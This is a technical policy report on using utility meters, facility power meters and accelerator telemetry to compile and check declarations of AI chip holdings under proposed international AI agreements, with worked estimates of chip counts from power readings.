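# Power Metering and Accelerator Telemetry as Automatic Declarations of AI Computing Capacity

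## What a compute declaration contains and which signals could fill it

Companies train and run advanced AI models in data centres that hold thousands of specialised processors, known as accelerators or AI chips. Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit how many of these chips a state or company may hold, or how much computation may go into a single model. Such limits require an initial inventory, which a compute declaration provides. In it, a state or an operator (the party that runs the data centre) reports which AI chips it holds, where they are and, in some schemes, what they run. An outside party, the verifier, can then check the declaration.

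People would normally compile such an inventory and submit it at intervals. Instruments might be able to produce it and keep it current automatically, and data centres already contain some candidates. The utility meter sits at the grid connection, and the electricity supplier uses it to bill the site. Facility power meters, further inside, measure the power drawn by the whole data centre or part of it at a given moment. Accelerators and servers also provide management telemetry, which is the readings they report about themselves: identity, power, temperature, memory use and utilisation. On NVIDIA chips, the standard software interface for these readings is the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML).

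### The fields and their possible sources

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty that lists specific fields for a compute declaration. It would give each party 120 days to submit a register of its larger chip clusters, with a cut-off of 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak arithmetic rate of a single NVIDIA H100 chip, 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit format. For each cluster, the register must state the location, the type and quantity of chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist, and the interconnects (the links over which chips exchange data). Parties must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

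The ownership field comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which proposes a registry in which data centre operators tell a central regulator which chips they own and where those chips are. The paper estimates that a regulator could set up the registry in less than a year. Total capacity can be calculated from the chip model and the number of chips. A field for permitted use would record what the agreement allows a given cluster to do.

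The table sets each field against the three signals.

| Field | Utility meter | Facility power meter | Management telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Address of the grid connection | Building or hall behind the meter | No physical address |
| Owner | Name on the account, which may be a landlord's | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chip model | Nothing | Nothing directly | Model name |
| Chip count | Rough estimate from total power | Closer estimate, if the meter covers only computing equipment | Number of chips that report |
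| Serial numbers | Nothing | Nothing | Serial number or other identifier |
| Capacity | Only through an estimated count and an assumed model | Only through an estimated count and an assumed model | Count multiplied by the model's published peak rate |
| Interconnect | Nothing | Nothing | Links inside a server, little about cabling between servers |
| Permitted use | Nothing | At most a pattern typical of some kind of work | Level of activity, not its purpose |

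Telemetry can fill far more of the declaration's fields than either meter can. But the operator also has the most control over it, since the operator owns the chips, the servers and the software that collects the readings. Two fields, ownership and permission, stay largely empty with any of these instruments because they are legal facts. A sensor may detect activity that looks like training, but whether that training is lawful depends on a licence or a treaty annex.

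A register fed only by live signals would also leave out chips in storage, a gap the table does not show. These chips draw no power and send no telemetry, but under the draft treaty, broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction.

### Chip count, computation and kind of work

The number of chips present, the amount of computation they performed, and the kind of work they did require separate evidence, but discussions of compute monitoring often conflate them.

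Which parts of a declaration matter depends on the rule. For a cap on ownership, the chip count is enough, because the cap applies regardless of what the chips do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that verifying such a cap requires only declarations of ownership and a way to confirm that no large undeclared clusters exist.

The draft treaty also limits individual training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a computation. Runs above 10²² FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. To enforce these limits, the verifier has to know both how much computation took place and whether it was training. The cluster cut-off follows from these thresholds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s working in 8-bit format at half their peak rate would need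 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

The kind of work is the hardest of the three to establish from outside. Training adjusts a model's internal parameters by repeatedly passing data through it, while inference runs the finished model to produce answers. Both consist of basic arithmetic, as Scher and Thiergart note, so no single operation shows that a chip is training a model. Climate models and other scientific programs also run on the same hardware.

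A single reading can settle one of these matters and leave the others open. If a hall of chips draws steady, near-maximum power for a month, the chips are evidently busy. But an observer cannot tell from the reading alone whether there are 1,000 of them or 1,400 more efficient ones, or whether they are training a new model or serving an existing one.

### Declaration, measurement and verification

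In arms control, a state declares what it has, inspectors measure it, and verification is the separate step of comparing the two. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how inspectors check a state's existing account of its declared nuclear facilities. Much of the measuring is simple. Inspectors count items, take dimensions with tape measures and tip cans of nuclear material to test their weight. They use radiation detectors and laboratory samples to look for subtler violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency also leaves unattended equipment, such as item counters, running at some sites.

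In an automatic declaration, the measurement would itself be the declaration, so telemetry that fills in the chip count could not also verify it. A match would prove only that the operator's software had copied its own figure correctly. The verifier needs a second source outside the operator's control, such as a physical count or an off-chip sensor (for example, a clamp around a power cable). Power metering is therefore useful even where it fills few fields, and its main value may be in testing a chip count that came from another source.

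### Power, time and computation in small numbers

A hypothetical site with 1,000 H100 chips is enough to introduce the quantities involved.

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity at a given moment, measured in watts. Energy is power accumulated over time, measured in watt-hours. A site that draws 1.2 megawatts (MW) all day uses 28.8 megawatt-hours. A site that draws 2.4 MW for twelve hours and nothing for the other twelve uses the same amount, so a daily energy total cannot distinguish the two.

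Thermal design power (TDP) is the sustained heat output that a chip's cooling is designed to handle, and analysts use it as a stand-in for full-load power. The H100 in its standard server form has a TDP of 700 watts, which gives 0.7 MW for the 1,000 chips. The whole site needs more because host processors, memory, networking and fans also draw power. Scher and Thiergart put a data centre with 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW per chip. Suppose these extras bring the smaller site's IT load, the power that reaches computing equipment, to 1.0 MW, and cooling and electrical losses take another 0.2 MW. The site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total energy divided by the energy that reaches computing equipment, is then 1.2. Anyone estimating the chips' power from the utility meter has to know or assume that ratio.

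Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that it actually achieves. (Management software often uses the same word for the share of time in which a chip is doing anything at all.) At 40% utilisation, the 1,000 chips perform about 3.4 × 10²² FLOP a day. They pass the draft treaty's monitoring threshold in seven hours and its prohibition threshold in 29 days. Three prohibited runs would fit between two of the treaty's 90-day register updates, which is one practical argument for a more continuous declaration than a form. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the quality of the software. Over that range, the same 1,000 chips could perform anywhere from less than 10²¹ to nearly 8 × 10²² FLOP in a day.

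Even a correct operation count needs interpreting. During training, chips often recompute intermediate results because storing them would take too much memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator truthfully declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP while its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵.

Large training runs also have a regular power cycle. Each chip works on its own portion of the data, then all of them exchange results before any can continue. Power tends to fall during the exchange and rise again afterwards. Each cycle, or iteration, takes about a second, though it can take longer. Scher and Thiergart use a figure of 6.2 seconds for an iteration that trains Meta's Llama model on 16 million tokens (word fragments).

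Whether an instrument captures the rhythm depends on its sampling rate, which is how often it takes a reading, and its averaging window, which is the span of time over which it merges readings into one stored number. Suppose a chip repeatedly draws 700 watts for 0.8 seconds and then 300 watts for 0.2 seconds. Ten readings a second would show eight high values and two low ones in each cycle. A meter that stores one average every quarter of an hour would merge 900 cycles into a single figure of 620 watts, the same as for a chip drawing a constant 620. Sampling once a second could also miss the rhythm, because every reading could fall at the same point in the cycle.

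Any method that infers the kind of work from such patterns will make mistakes. Its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted activity that it wrongly flags, and the figure means little unless the reader knows whether it applies to time windows or whole runs. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of one-hour windows would raise about 88 false alarms a year at a site running permitted inference around the clock. If the 1% applied to whole runs, a site with 50 permitted runs a year would have about one false alarm every two years.

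### What earlier proposals would do with these signals

Interest in monitoring AI through its hardware came before any serious study of power meters. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a design with three parts, none of which measures power. Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The operator would keep training records that explain each fingerprint. Supply-chain monitoring would establish who owns which chips.

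The scheme requires an accurate chip count. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that each serial number matches the one they requested, which confirms that the operator has not secretly sold the chip. To catch a training run as large as the one for Google's PaLM model within 30 days, with 90% probability, they would need to examine about 29 chips a year out of 1,000, or about 2,980 out of 100,000. If an operator left half its chips off the list, it could do the prohibited work on those, and sampling the listed half would not expose it.

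Shavit would have preferred chips to report remotely, but this would depend on attestation, in which a device cryptographically signs a statement about its own identity or state. An operator with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine the mechanism that produces the signature, so the design retains physical inspection. Any declaration that relies on chips' reports about themselves has the same weakness, and ordinary management telemetry does not have to be signed.

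*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring among the methods a state can use without the other side's consent. The state would obtain grid data through espionage or place devices that measure grid activity. It would then convert the energy reaching a data centre into an approximate number of operations and judge whether the facility exceeds its permitted size. Wasil and colleagues concede that such coarse measurements may detect only large violations. They treat automatic tracking of chip locations and automatic notification of unauthorised use as separate methods, which depend on rules about chip design. Neither of these two methods uses a power meter, but they come closer than anything else in these proposals to a declaration that updates itself.

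Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, network taps that intercept data between chips, off-chip analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The sensors would measure quantities such as power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. These measurements would be used for compute accounting, which means checking that the uses an operator has already declared add up to nearly all the computing its known data centres performed.

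They offer three ways to do the sum. The simplest counts chip-hours, one chip active for one hour, using electricity meters on the units that distribute power to each server. The verifier then assumes that the declared work ran efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose the 1,000-chip site is active for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and its operator declares work totalling 10²⁴ FLOP. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that work would take about 562,000 chip-hours, leaving 158,000 (22%) unaccounted for. But if the operator's software achieved only 40%, the same work would have taken about 702,000 chip-hours, and almost no chip-hours would be unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues recognise that a verifier could wrongly accuse an honest but inefficient operator. They suggest that the verifier assume a realistic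 best utilisation and help the operator reach it.

A second method estimates operations directly, by multiplying measured energy use by the number of operations the chip performs per unit of energy. That conversion factor varies with the type of work, temperature, clock speed and wear. The remaining method compares the detailed pattern of power or data traffic with the pattern expected from the declared workload. It could expose a substituted workload even when the totals match, though Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to imitate the expected pattern in fewer chip-hours.

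Small error bars might require a sensor on every AI chip, which means millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be far cheaper but less precise. Baker and colleagues also limit their claims to large-scale use, meaning thousands of chips over several months, and say that many of the technologies involved still need to be built or stress-tested.

Scher and Thiergart consider using power draw, core utilisation and the volume of data moving within and between servers to identify the kind of work the chips are doing. They doubt that this would work against a determined state, because an operator could probably disguise training as inference by accepting a slowdown of around 20%, an expense well within a government's budget. They propose letting inspectors see the code briefly. While the chips run an approved workload, the inspectors record its power and network readings as a baseline,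 and afterwards they check only that the readings stay close to it. Each new type of workload needs a new baseline and another code inspection. The approach seems sound in principle, but inspectors must be sure that the code they are shown is the code that is running, and Scher and Thiergart leave open how much access that would take.

Article VII of the treaty draft provides for continuous on-site verification of chip use and lists methods that the treaty's technical body may adopt, without choosing among them: measurements of power, heat and network traffic; inspectors; tamper-proof cameras; on-chip mechanisms; the operator's own declaration of workloads; and the re-running of those workloads. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues expect only "some clues" from measurements at a data centre's perimeter, and look to a combination of methods for reasonable assurance.

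Article VII also has a fallback for cases where no available method gives enough assurance about what the chips are doing. The operator must then switch the chips off, and the verifier must keep confirming that they stay off. This is much easier to check with a power meter than any of the other tasks. Scher and Thiergart expect that a verifier could confirm a shutdown from the site's power draw, provided it also knows what generators the site has.

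## What utility and facility meters record today

Data centres already contain many electricity meters. Electricity companies installed some to bill the site and keep the grid stable, and operators installed the rest to run the building and charge tenants. The readings therefore vary widely in speed, accuracy and ownership.

### From the grid connection to the server

Large sites usually take power at high voltage, often 100 kilovolts (kV) or more, through a substation that steps the voltage down. The utility meter is at or near this substation. It cannot carry the full current, so instrument transformers supply it with a much smaller, proportional current. The meter records the total energy used in each billing interval, commonly 15 minutes in the United States and much of the EU and 30 minutes in Britain. Meters for large customers typically have accuracy classes that allow an error of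 0.2% or 0.5% at normal loads, and the instrument transformers add a similar error. On the 1.2 MW site described earlier, an error of 1% would be 12 kW.

The utility or network company normally owns this meter, seals it and reads it remotely. The site's operator usually controls every other meter that measures only that site. The customer can see the readings too, often by the next day.

Grid operators, the organisations that balance supply and demand, need more frequent data than this. Their control systems poll substations every few seconds for power and voltage. A substation that reports every four seconds produces 21,600 readings a day, compared with 96 from a 15-minute meter. Some substations also have phasor measurement units, which report 30 or 60 times a second. Fault recorders take a thousand or more samples a second but keep only those from around a disturbance. However, these instruments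 often cover a line or substation that serves several customers, so their readings may not isolate one data centre.

A 15-minute energy total can't show whether a site disconnected briefly or used less power throughout the interval. A two-minute disconnection lowers the total by 13%, as does running at 87% power for all 15 minutes. Grid operators need to know which happened. On 22 July 2026, a fault on one line in Virginia led data centres to disconnect from the network of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. According to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026), which cites PJM's review, load on the network fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW.

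Inside the site, transfer switchgear selects between the grid and backup generators, which usually burn diesel. A meter at the grid connection does not record the generators' output. The supply for computing equipment then passes through an uninterruptible power system (UPS), whose batteries provide power during an outage until the generators start. Cooling plant usually runs on separate circuits, so the output of the UPS is close to the IT load. Dividing the site's total energy by the energy output of the UPS gives a measured PUE, so the verifier does not have to assume one.

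Power distribution units (PDUs) split the supply among rows of racks, and smaller units in each rack feed the servers. In a colocation data centre, where tenants install their own equipment, the landlord often bills tenants using meters on these circuits. Each server's power supplies also report how much power they draw, as part of the server's management telemetry.

The table gives typical values for each point. Equipment, contracts and national rules vary.

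| Metering point | Usual interval | Usual accuracy | Usual owner | Who normally sees the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility meter | 15 or 30 minutes | Within about 1%, with its transformers | Utility or network company | Supplier, grid operator, customer |
| Substation instruments | A few seconds; up to 60 readings a second at some sites | About 1% | Transmission company | Grid operator |
| Backup generators | Running logs, or every few seconds in use | A few per cent | Data centre operator | Operator; regulators in summary |
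| UPS | Seconds to minutes | 1–5% | Data centre operator | Operator |
| PDUs and rack units | About a minute | 1% if used for billing, otherwise up to 5% | Landlord or tenant | Landlord and tenant |
| Server power supplies | About a second | A few per cent | Owner of the server | Owner of the server |

As with telemetry, the most detailed readings come from equipment that the operator controls. Facility software also tends to reduce old readings to hourly averages, so a verifier who asked for last year's data might get much less detail than the instruments recorded.

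### The EU database

The EU has the most developed reporting duty for data centres. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of sites with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, enough for roughly 500 H100s, to report to a European database. Reports are due by 15 May each year and cover the previous calendar year. The database has a programming interface, so operators could in principle file directly from their metering software.

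The operator reports the site's name, type, opening date, owner, operator and municipality code. It also reports the installed IT power, the total energy used and the energy that reached computing equipment. Other fields cover floor area, water, waste heat, renewable energy and network traffic.

The regulation requires operators to meter total energy at the input to the site, ahead of the transfer switchgear, and to measure backup generation separately. They must meter IT energy at every UPS that serves computing equipment, or at the PDUs if the site has no UPS. They must also keep a record of the measuring points and devices for at least ten years, which would help an inspector trace a reported figure back to an instrument.

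None of the fields covers AI chips. The nearest is server capacity, which adds up each server's score on a standard performance benchmark. Operators may look up that score by the part number of the server's CPU, its general-purpose main processor, and the form has no entry for the model or number of accelerators. They need to include only servers installed since the regulation took effect in June 2024. Installed IT power is a better guide to scale, but it covers all servers, storage and network equipment, so ten megawatts of web hosting and ten megawatts of AI training would give the same entry.

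The figures are also old. Server capacity describes the equipment in place on 31 December, so if an operator files on 15 May, the figure is already four and a half months old. It remains the latest on file for another year, by which time it is 500 days old. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require an update every 90 days.

Compliance has been poor. About 770 sites, roughly 36% of those eligible, took part in the first round, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The Green Web Foundation found that Czechia reported nothing and that only about one in six Irish data centres reported, and it knew of no consequences for those that did not. The Netherlands received reports from 104 sites in 2025, out of an estimated 184 to 289. According to the Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness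 of EED* (2025), 27% of the Dutch sites that reported, with 48% of the reported floor space, left out their total and IT energy use.

The reporting duty falls on whoever runs the building, which is part of the problem. A colocation landlord may not know which servers its tenants have installed, and the regulation allowed landlords to give partial server data in the first two reporting rounds. The Uptime Institute has proposed that operators of IT equipment report its capacity directly, under an anonymous identifier, above a threshold of 100 to 250 kW. A compute declaration would also need to come from the tenant, who knows which chips are installed, but it could not be anonymous because an agreement has to assign chips to an owner.

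The Commission can see every entry in the database, and each member state can see those from its own territory, but both must keep the data on individual sites confidential. The database publishes only national and EU-wide totals and averages. Its largest size class covers everything above 10 MW, which groups a 12 MW site with a gigawatt campus. Some site-level data is still public because the directive also requires operators to publish information themselves, except for trade secrets.

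A member state could probably consult its own entries when it prepares or checks a declaration, since the regulation lists planning and decision-making among the purposes of the data. Sharing those entries with a foreign government or a treaty body seems to require the operator's consent or new legislation.

The Commission has also been working on a public energy label for data centres. Jones Day's *Green Data Centers Pioneering Energy Efficiency and Sustainability in the EU* (2026) describes a plan for the database to generate these labels automatically. Under the European Commission's draft (2026), each label would give the data centre's name, type, operator and location, and the period covered. The label would be close in form to an automatic declaration, but it would draw on the same annual reports, so it would be no more current or complete than they are.

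### Federal surveys in the United States

As of early December 2026, the United States has no comparable database. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), estimates national consumption with a model that starts from shipments of IT equipment and the typical electricity use of each device. A verifier with a power meter would have to work in the other direction, inferring the equipment from the electricity.

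The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, is trying to fill the gap with three voluntary pilot surveys, launched in March 2026. One covers Texas, one Washington state, and one Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the EIA (2026) listed the topics: annual electricity use, on-site generation, type of data centre, floor space, PUE and "server metrics". It planned pilots in at least three more states, followed by a mandatory national survey.

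The EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November. It would cover data centres designed for at least 1 MW of IT load and have about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Each would file once a year, starting in 2027 with data for 2026. The EIA has not listed the questions or said in its notice whether answering would be compulsory. It can probably compel answers. In a letter to the agency, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren cites a 1974 law that lets the EIA require consumption data from major energy users.

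"Server metrics" could in principle include accelerators, but the answers could not easily become part of a declaration. The EIA intends to collect them under a 2018 confidentiality law and publish only aggregates. That law allows identifiable answers to be used only for statistical purposes unless the respondent agrees otherwise, and checking compliance with an AI agreement is not a statistical purpose. Creating a site-level register of chips under a separate law would be simpler for the United States than repurposing the survey.

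Utilities may become a second source of federal data. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on the legal news service JD Supra, Congress passed a bill on 1 December that would make the EIA add computing sites to Form EIA-861, which utilities file every year. The agency would then have figures from someone other than the data centre operator, though again only about electricity.

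### Rules for large users of the grid

Grid regulators have moved faster than the statisticians because sudden changes in data centre load threaten grid stability. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, issued its highest level of alert about these loads. Electricity Forum's *NERC Level 3 Alert Raises Urgency on Data Centers* cites reports of facilities that abruptly dropped load or caused rapid oscillations, and says the alert also covers dynamic recording, which captures fast changes in power and voltage. Grid companies had until 3 August to answer 33 questions, but Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that they face no penalty for not carrying out the recommended actions.

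In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit binding standards, with criteria for which companies must register, by the end of 2026. NERC's first proposal would have covered sites with a combined load of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kV or more (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers*, 2026). In August, NERC raised those thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kV and created separate registrations for the owner and the operator of a "computational load", according to Ampyx Cyber. The standards passed their final industry ballot in October but still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). In November, NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*,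 2026).

Three of the draft standards listed by NERC (2026) concern data. CLO-001 covers connection studies and modelling data, CLO-002 covers operational data and communications, and CLO-003 covers protection and disturbance monitoring. According to slides from ERCOT (2026), the Texas grid operator, the organisations running the grid would specify under CLO-002 the data they need from each site for planning and real-time monitoring. CLO-001 would require evidence that a site's electrical model matches the design and settings of its installed equipment.

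These readings could be only seconds old, more recent than any others in the public reporting schemes. Disturbance recorders might also capture the repeated rises and falls in power use during a large training run. But the standards would leave out most sites, because the 50 MW threshold corresponds to about 40,000 H100s at 1.2 kW per chip. "Computational load" also includes cryptocurrency mining, so registration would not show that a site runs AI. An electrical model describes how equipment responds to changes in voltage, which a company can document without listing its accelerators.

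A grid operator may ask only for data that reliability requires, so it would also struggle to justify a request for chip serial numbers. US rules on critical energy infrastructure would restrict the release of much of the data it does collect. A treaty verifier would need separate legal authority, even if it received the data over the same communication links.

Several rules deal with connection capacity instead. According to 商傳媒, FERC has approved a proposal requiring utilities in PJM's territory to report customers of 50 MW or more to a large-load register. Texas's Senate Bill 6 (2025) requires new customers of 75 MW or more to tell the utility about their backup generation and any similar connection request elsewhere in the state.

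The Texas rule on duplicate requests reflects a wider problem with capacity data: developers often request connections they never use. States and utilities have begun to introduce special tariffs to discourage speculative projects (Martucci, 2026, *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*). The US Department of Energy has urged FERC to support continuous tracking of whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Only the capacity of connections already in service would be useful for a compute declaration, since a data centre may never be built even after its developer requests a connection.

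### Fields that existing metering could fill

The simplest legal way to get meter data is with the customer's consent. The EU's 2019 Electricity Directive lets customers authorise a third party to receive their metering data, and many US utilities offer a similar service called Green Button. An international agreement could require operators to sign such an authorisation for every declared site. The verifier would then receive interval readings directly from the utility, often within about a day, without waiting for an annual report or relying on the operator's software.

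With this arrangement, existing metering could fill in the site, connection capacity and energy fields of a declaration. The energy figure would be the most reliable, because it comes from an accurate instrument that the operator does not own. The connection capacity would only set an upper limit on the power the site can draw from the grid, and a new data centre may take years to reach that limit.

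None of the EU or US schemes in force records chip model, chip count or permitted use, so those fields of a declaration would remain blank. Adding a survey question about accelerators would produce another annual figure supplied by the operator.

Meter data is also useful only once someone has identified the right meter. The draft treaty's cut-off of 16 H100-equivalents corresponds to a load of about 19 kW, which would add little to a large office building's electricity bill. The utility would record that energy accurately, but its records would not identify the building as a data centre. Finding clusters of that size requires other evidence, such as chip sales records or inspections.

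## Estimating the number of chips from a power reading

An electricity meter does not count chips, but anyone who knows how much power each chip needs can divide a site's power by that amount. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives the formula for the opposite calculation, from a known number of chips to a cluster's peak power:

peak power = TDP × number of chips × allowance for other hardware × PUE

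The allowance covers host processors, network switches and storage. Epoch AI sets it at 1.82, based on NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server with eight H100 chips. NVIDIA rates the server at up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 watts per chip, which is 1.82 times the chip's own 700 watts.

Rearranging the formula gives the chip count:

number of chips = peak power ÷ (TDP × allowance × PUE)

### A 100 MW example

Suppose a site draws 100 MW at full load, contains only H100s and has a PUE of 1.2. Each chip then accounts for 700 × 1.82 × 1.2 = 1,529 watts at the grid connection, so the site holds about 65,400 chips.

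That answer depends on several assumptions, and the table shows the effect of changing each one separately. The two alternative PUE values, 1.09 and 1.4, come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes how the group estimates the size of AI data centres. The first is Google's average across its sites in 2025, and the second is the default for operators other than the largest cloud companies. *Methodology* also adds 14% for computing equipment outside the AI servers, which raises the allowance from 1.82 to 2.07.

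The last two rows replace the H100 with an older NVIDIA chip, the 400-watt A100, and a newer one, the 1,000-watt B200. The A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations a second, about 32% of the H100's peak rate. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, rate the B200 at about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

| Assumption changed | Chips at 100 MW | H100-equivalents |
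|---|---|---|
| None | 65,400 | 65,400 |
| PUE of 1.09 | 72,000 | 72,000 |
| PUE of 1.4 | 56,100 | 56,100 |
| Allowance of 2.07 | 57,500 | 57,500 |
| Servers averaging 70% of full-load power | 93,400 | 93,400 |
| A100 chips | 114,500 | 36,100 |
| B200 chips | 45,800 | 114,500 |

If all these assumptions are uncertain at once, a 100 MW reading could correspond to between about 34,500 and 180,000 chips. Knowing that the chips are H100s narrows the range to between 49,300 and 102,900, still a factor of two. By comparison, a 1% error in the meter changes the estimate by about 650 chips.

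The 70% in the table is a share of full-load power, not utilisation. A chip can draw close to its TDP while running at 40% of its peak arithmetic rate, because moving data in and out of memory also takes power. The energy per operation varies too. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), which covers a single device, finds that power alone constrains hidden computing "only weakly".

### Installed capacity, peak draw and average draw

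Installed capacity is the power that a site's electrical and cooling equipment can support. Peak draw is the highest power the site has actually used, and average draw is its energy use divided by time. Public statements are often unclear about which of these figures they give and whether it includes cooling. OpenAI, for example, estimated that it had 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* interprets this as the peak power of the computing equipment alone, which would be enough for 1.49 million H100s at 1,274 watts each. Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). If OpenAI meant facility power, 1.9 GW would support only 1.15 million H100s.

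Peak draw gives a lower bound on the chip count, because the site must have enough equipment to use that much power. Suppose the example site peaks at 100 MW, and the verifier knows that 10 MW goes to ordinary servers and their cooling. If each H100 can account for at most 1,529 watts, the other 90 MW requires at least 58,900 H100s. The verifier also has to rule out dummy loads, which use power without doing useful work.

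Average draw gives a weaker lower bound. If the site averages 70 MW, the same deduction leaves 60 MW, which implies at least 39,200 chips. The actual count is higher if some chips were idle or lightly loaded for part of the period.

Installed capacity sets an upper bound only on the number of chips that can run at full power at the same time. A 120 MW connection could support about 78,500 H100s at 1,529 watts each. A cautious verifier would add any on-site generation to the connection's capacity and use the lowest plausible power per chip, both of which raise the limit. Operators can also set chips to run below their TDP, so the same connection could support more of them. Installed capacity does not limit the number of chips that are switched off or in storage.

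The PUE must match the type of reading. Annual PUE is a ratio of energy totals, while Epoch AI uses a "peak PUE", the ratio of facility capacity to IT capacity. Peak PUE tends to be higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. If a verifier applied an annual PUE of 1.09 to a peak reading from a site whose peak PUE was 1.2, the chip count would be 10% too high.

### Idle chips and ordinary servers

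Suppose an idle H100 draws 70 watts, a tenth of its TDP. Five thousand idle chips would then draw 0.35 MW, plus whatever their servers' fans and processors use. On a 100 MW site, the chips' 0.35 MW is well within a 1% meter error, which is 1 MW, and chips that are switched off add nothing to the reading.

Equipment unrelated to AI instead makes the estimate too high. If 20 MW of the example site's power went to web hosting and storage, a verifier who assumed all the site's power went to AI would overcount by about 13,100 H100s.

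Meters on individual racks could help distinguish AI chips from other hardware. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that a rack of 72 recent NVIDIA chips draws more than 100 kW, compared with about 10 kW for a typical rack in other data centres. But a rack with a single eight-chip H100 server also draws about 10 kW, so low power does not rule out AI chips.

### The smallest inventory change a meter can show

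If the operator removes 5,000 H100s with their servers, the example site's full-load power falls by 7.6 MW. That many chips is more than 300 times the draft treaty's cut-off of 16 H100-equivalents. A utility meter would easily register the drop, especially since any constant calibration error largely cancels out when the verifier compares readings from the same meter. But ordinary changes in workload can change the site's power by just as much.

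*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that AI loads can rise or fall by tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when thousands of chips start a job, save their progress or recover from a fault. Those figures are for training campuses, which it puts at 300 MW to 10 GW, so swings at the example site would be smaller. Southern Company, a US utility, limits oscillations in a facility's power to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026). That limit is equivalent to about 6,500 H100s at full load. A momentary reading could therefore mislead a verifier, but 15-minute averages would cancel out most oscillations this fast.

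Averaging does not remove slower changes in power. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the number of busy servers rising through the working day, falling overnight and varying by week and season. Cooling demand also changes. At the example site, which has an IT load of 83.3 MW, a rise in PUE from 1.20 to 1.29 during hot weather would add 7.5 MW and almost exactly offset the removal of 5,000 chips. Metering the UPS output would avoid the cooling problem.

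Work can also move to the remaining chips. Suppose all 65,400 chips average 80% of full-load power before 5,000 are removed. If the other 60,400 take over the work, their average rises to about 87% and the site's total power barely changes, so averaging more readings would not reveal the loss.

Longer records make it easier to detect a change in consumption. If daily averages varied independently with a standard deviation of 5 MW, comparing the 30 days before a change with the 30 days after would reveal a shift as small as about 2.6 MW, equivalent to 1,700 chips at full load. But the verifier still couldn't tell whether the operator had removed chips or lost customers. The 5 MW figure is hypothetical, and real values are hard to obtain because large cloud companies rarely disclose their facilities' loads, as *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) notes.

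A scheduled test would remove much of the ambiguity. The operator would run every declared chip at full load for an agreed period while the verifier measured the IT load. If repeated tests agreed to within 0.5%, the smallest detectable change at the example site would be about 330 chips, which is still 20 times the treaty's cut-off. The test would also interrupt the site's normal work, and it would not detect undeclared chips that stayed off.

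### Why chip generation matters more than meter accuracy

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how much the chip model matters. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. Capacity per megawatt would rise from about 840 to 2,290 H100-equivalents, or 2.7 times. (Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by peak rate in 8-bit format, while the draft treaty uses 16-bit, so the two can differ for some chips.)

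The contrast between individual buildings is even greater. Each has an estimated 79 MW of IT power, but the later ones would contain newer generations of Google's TPUs.

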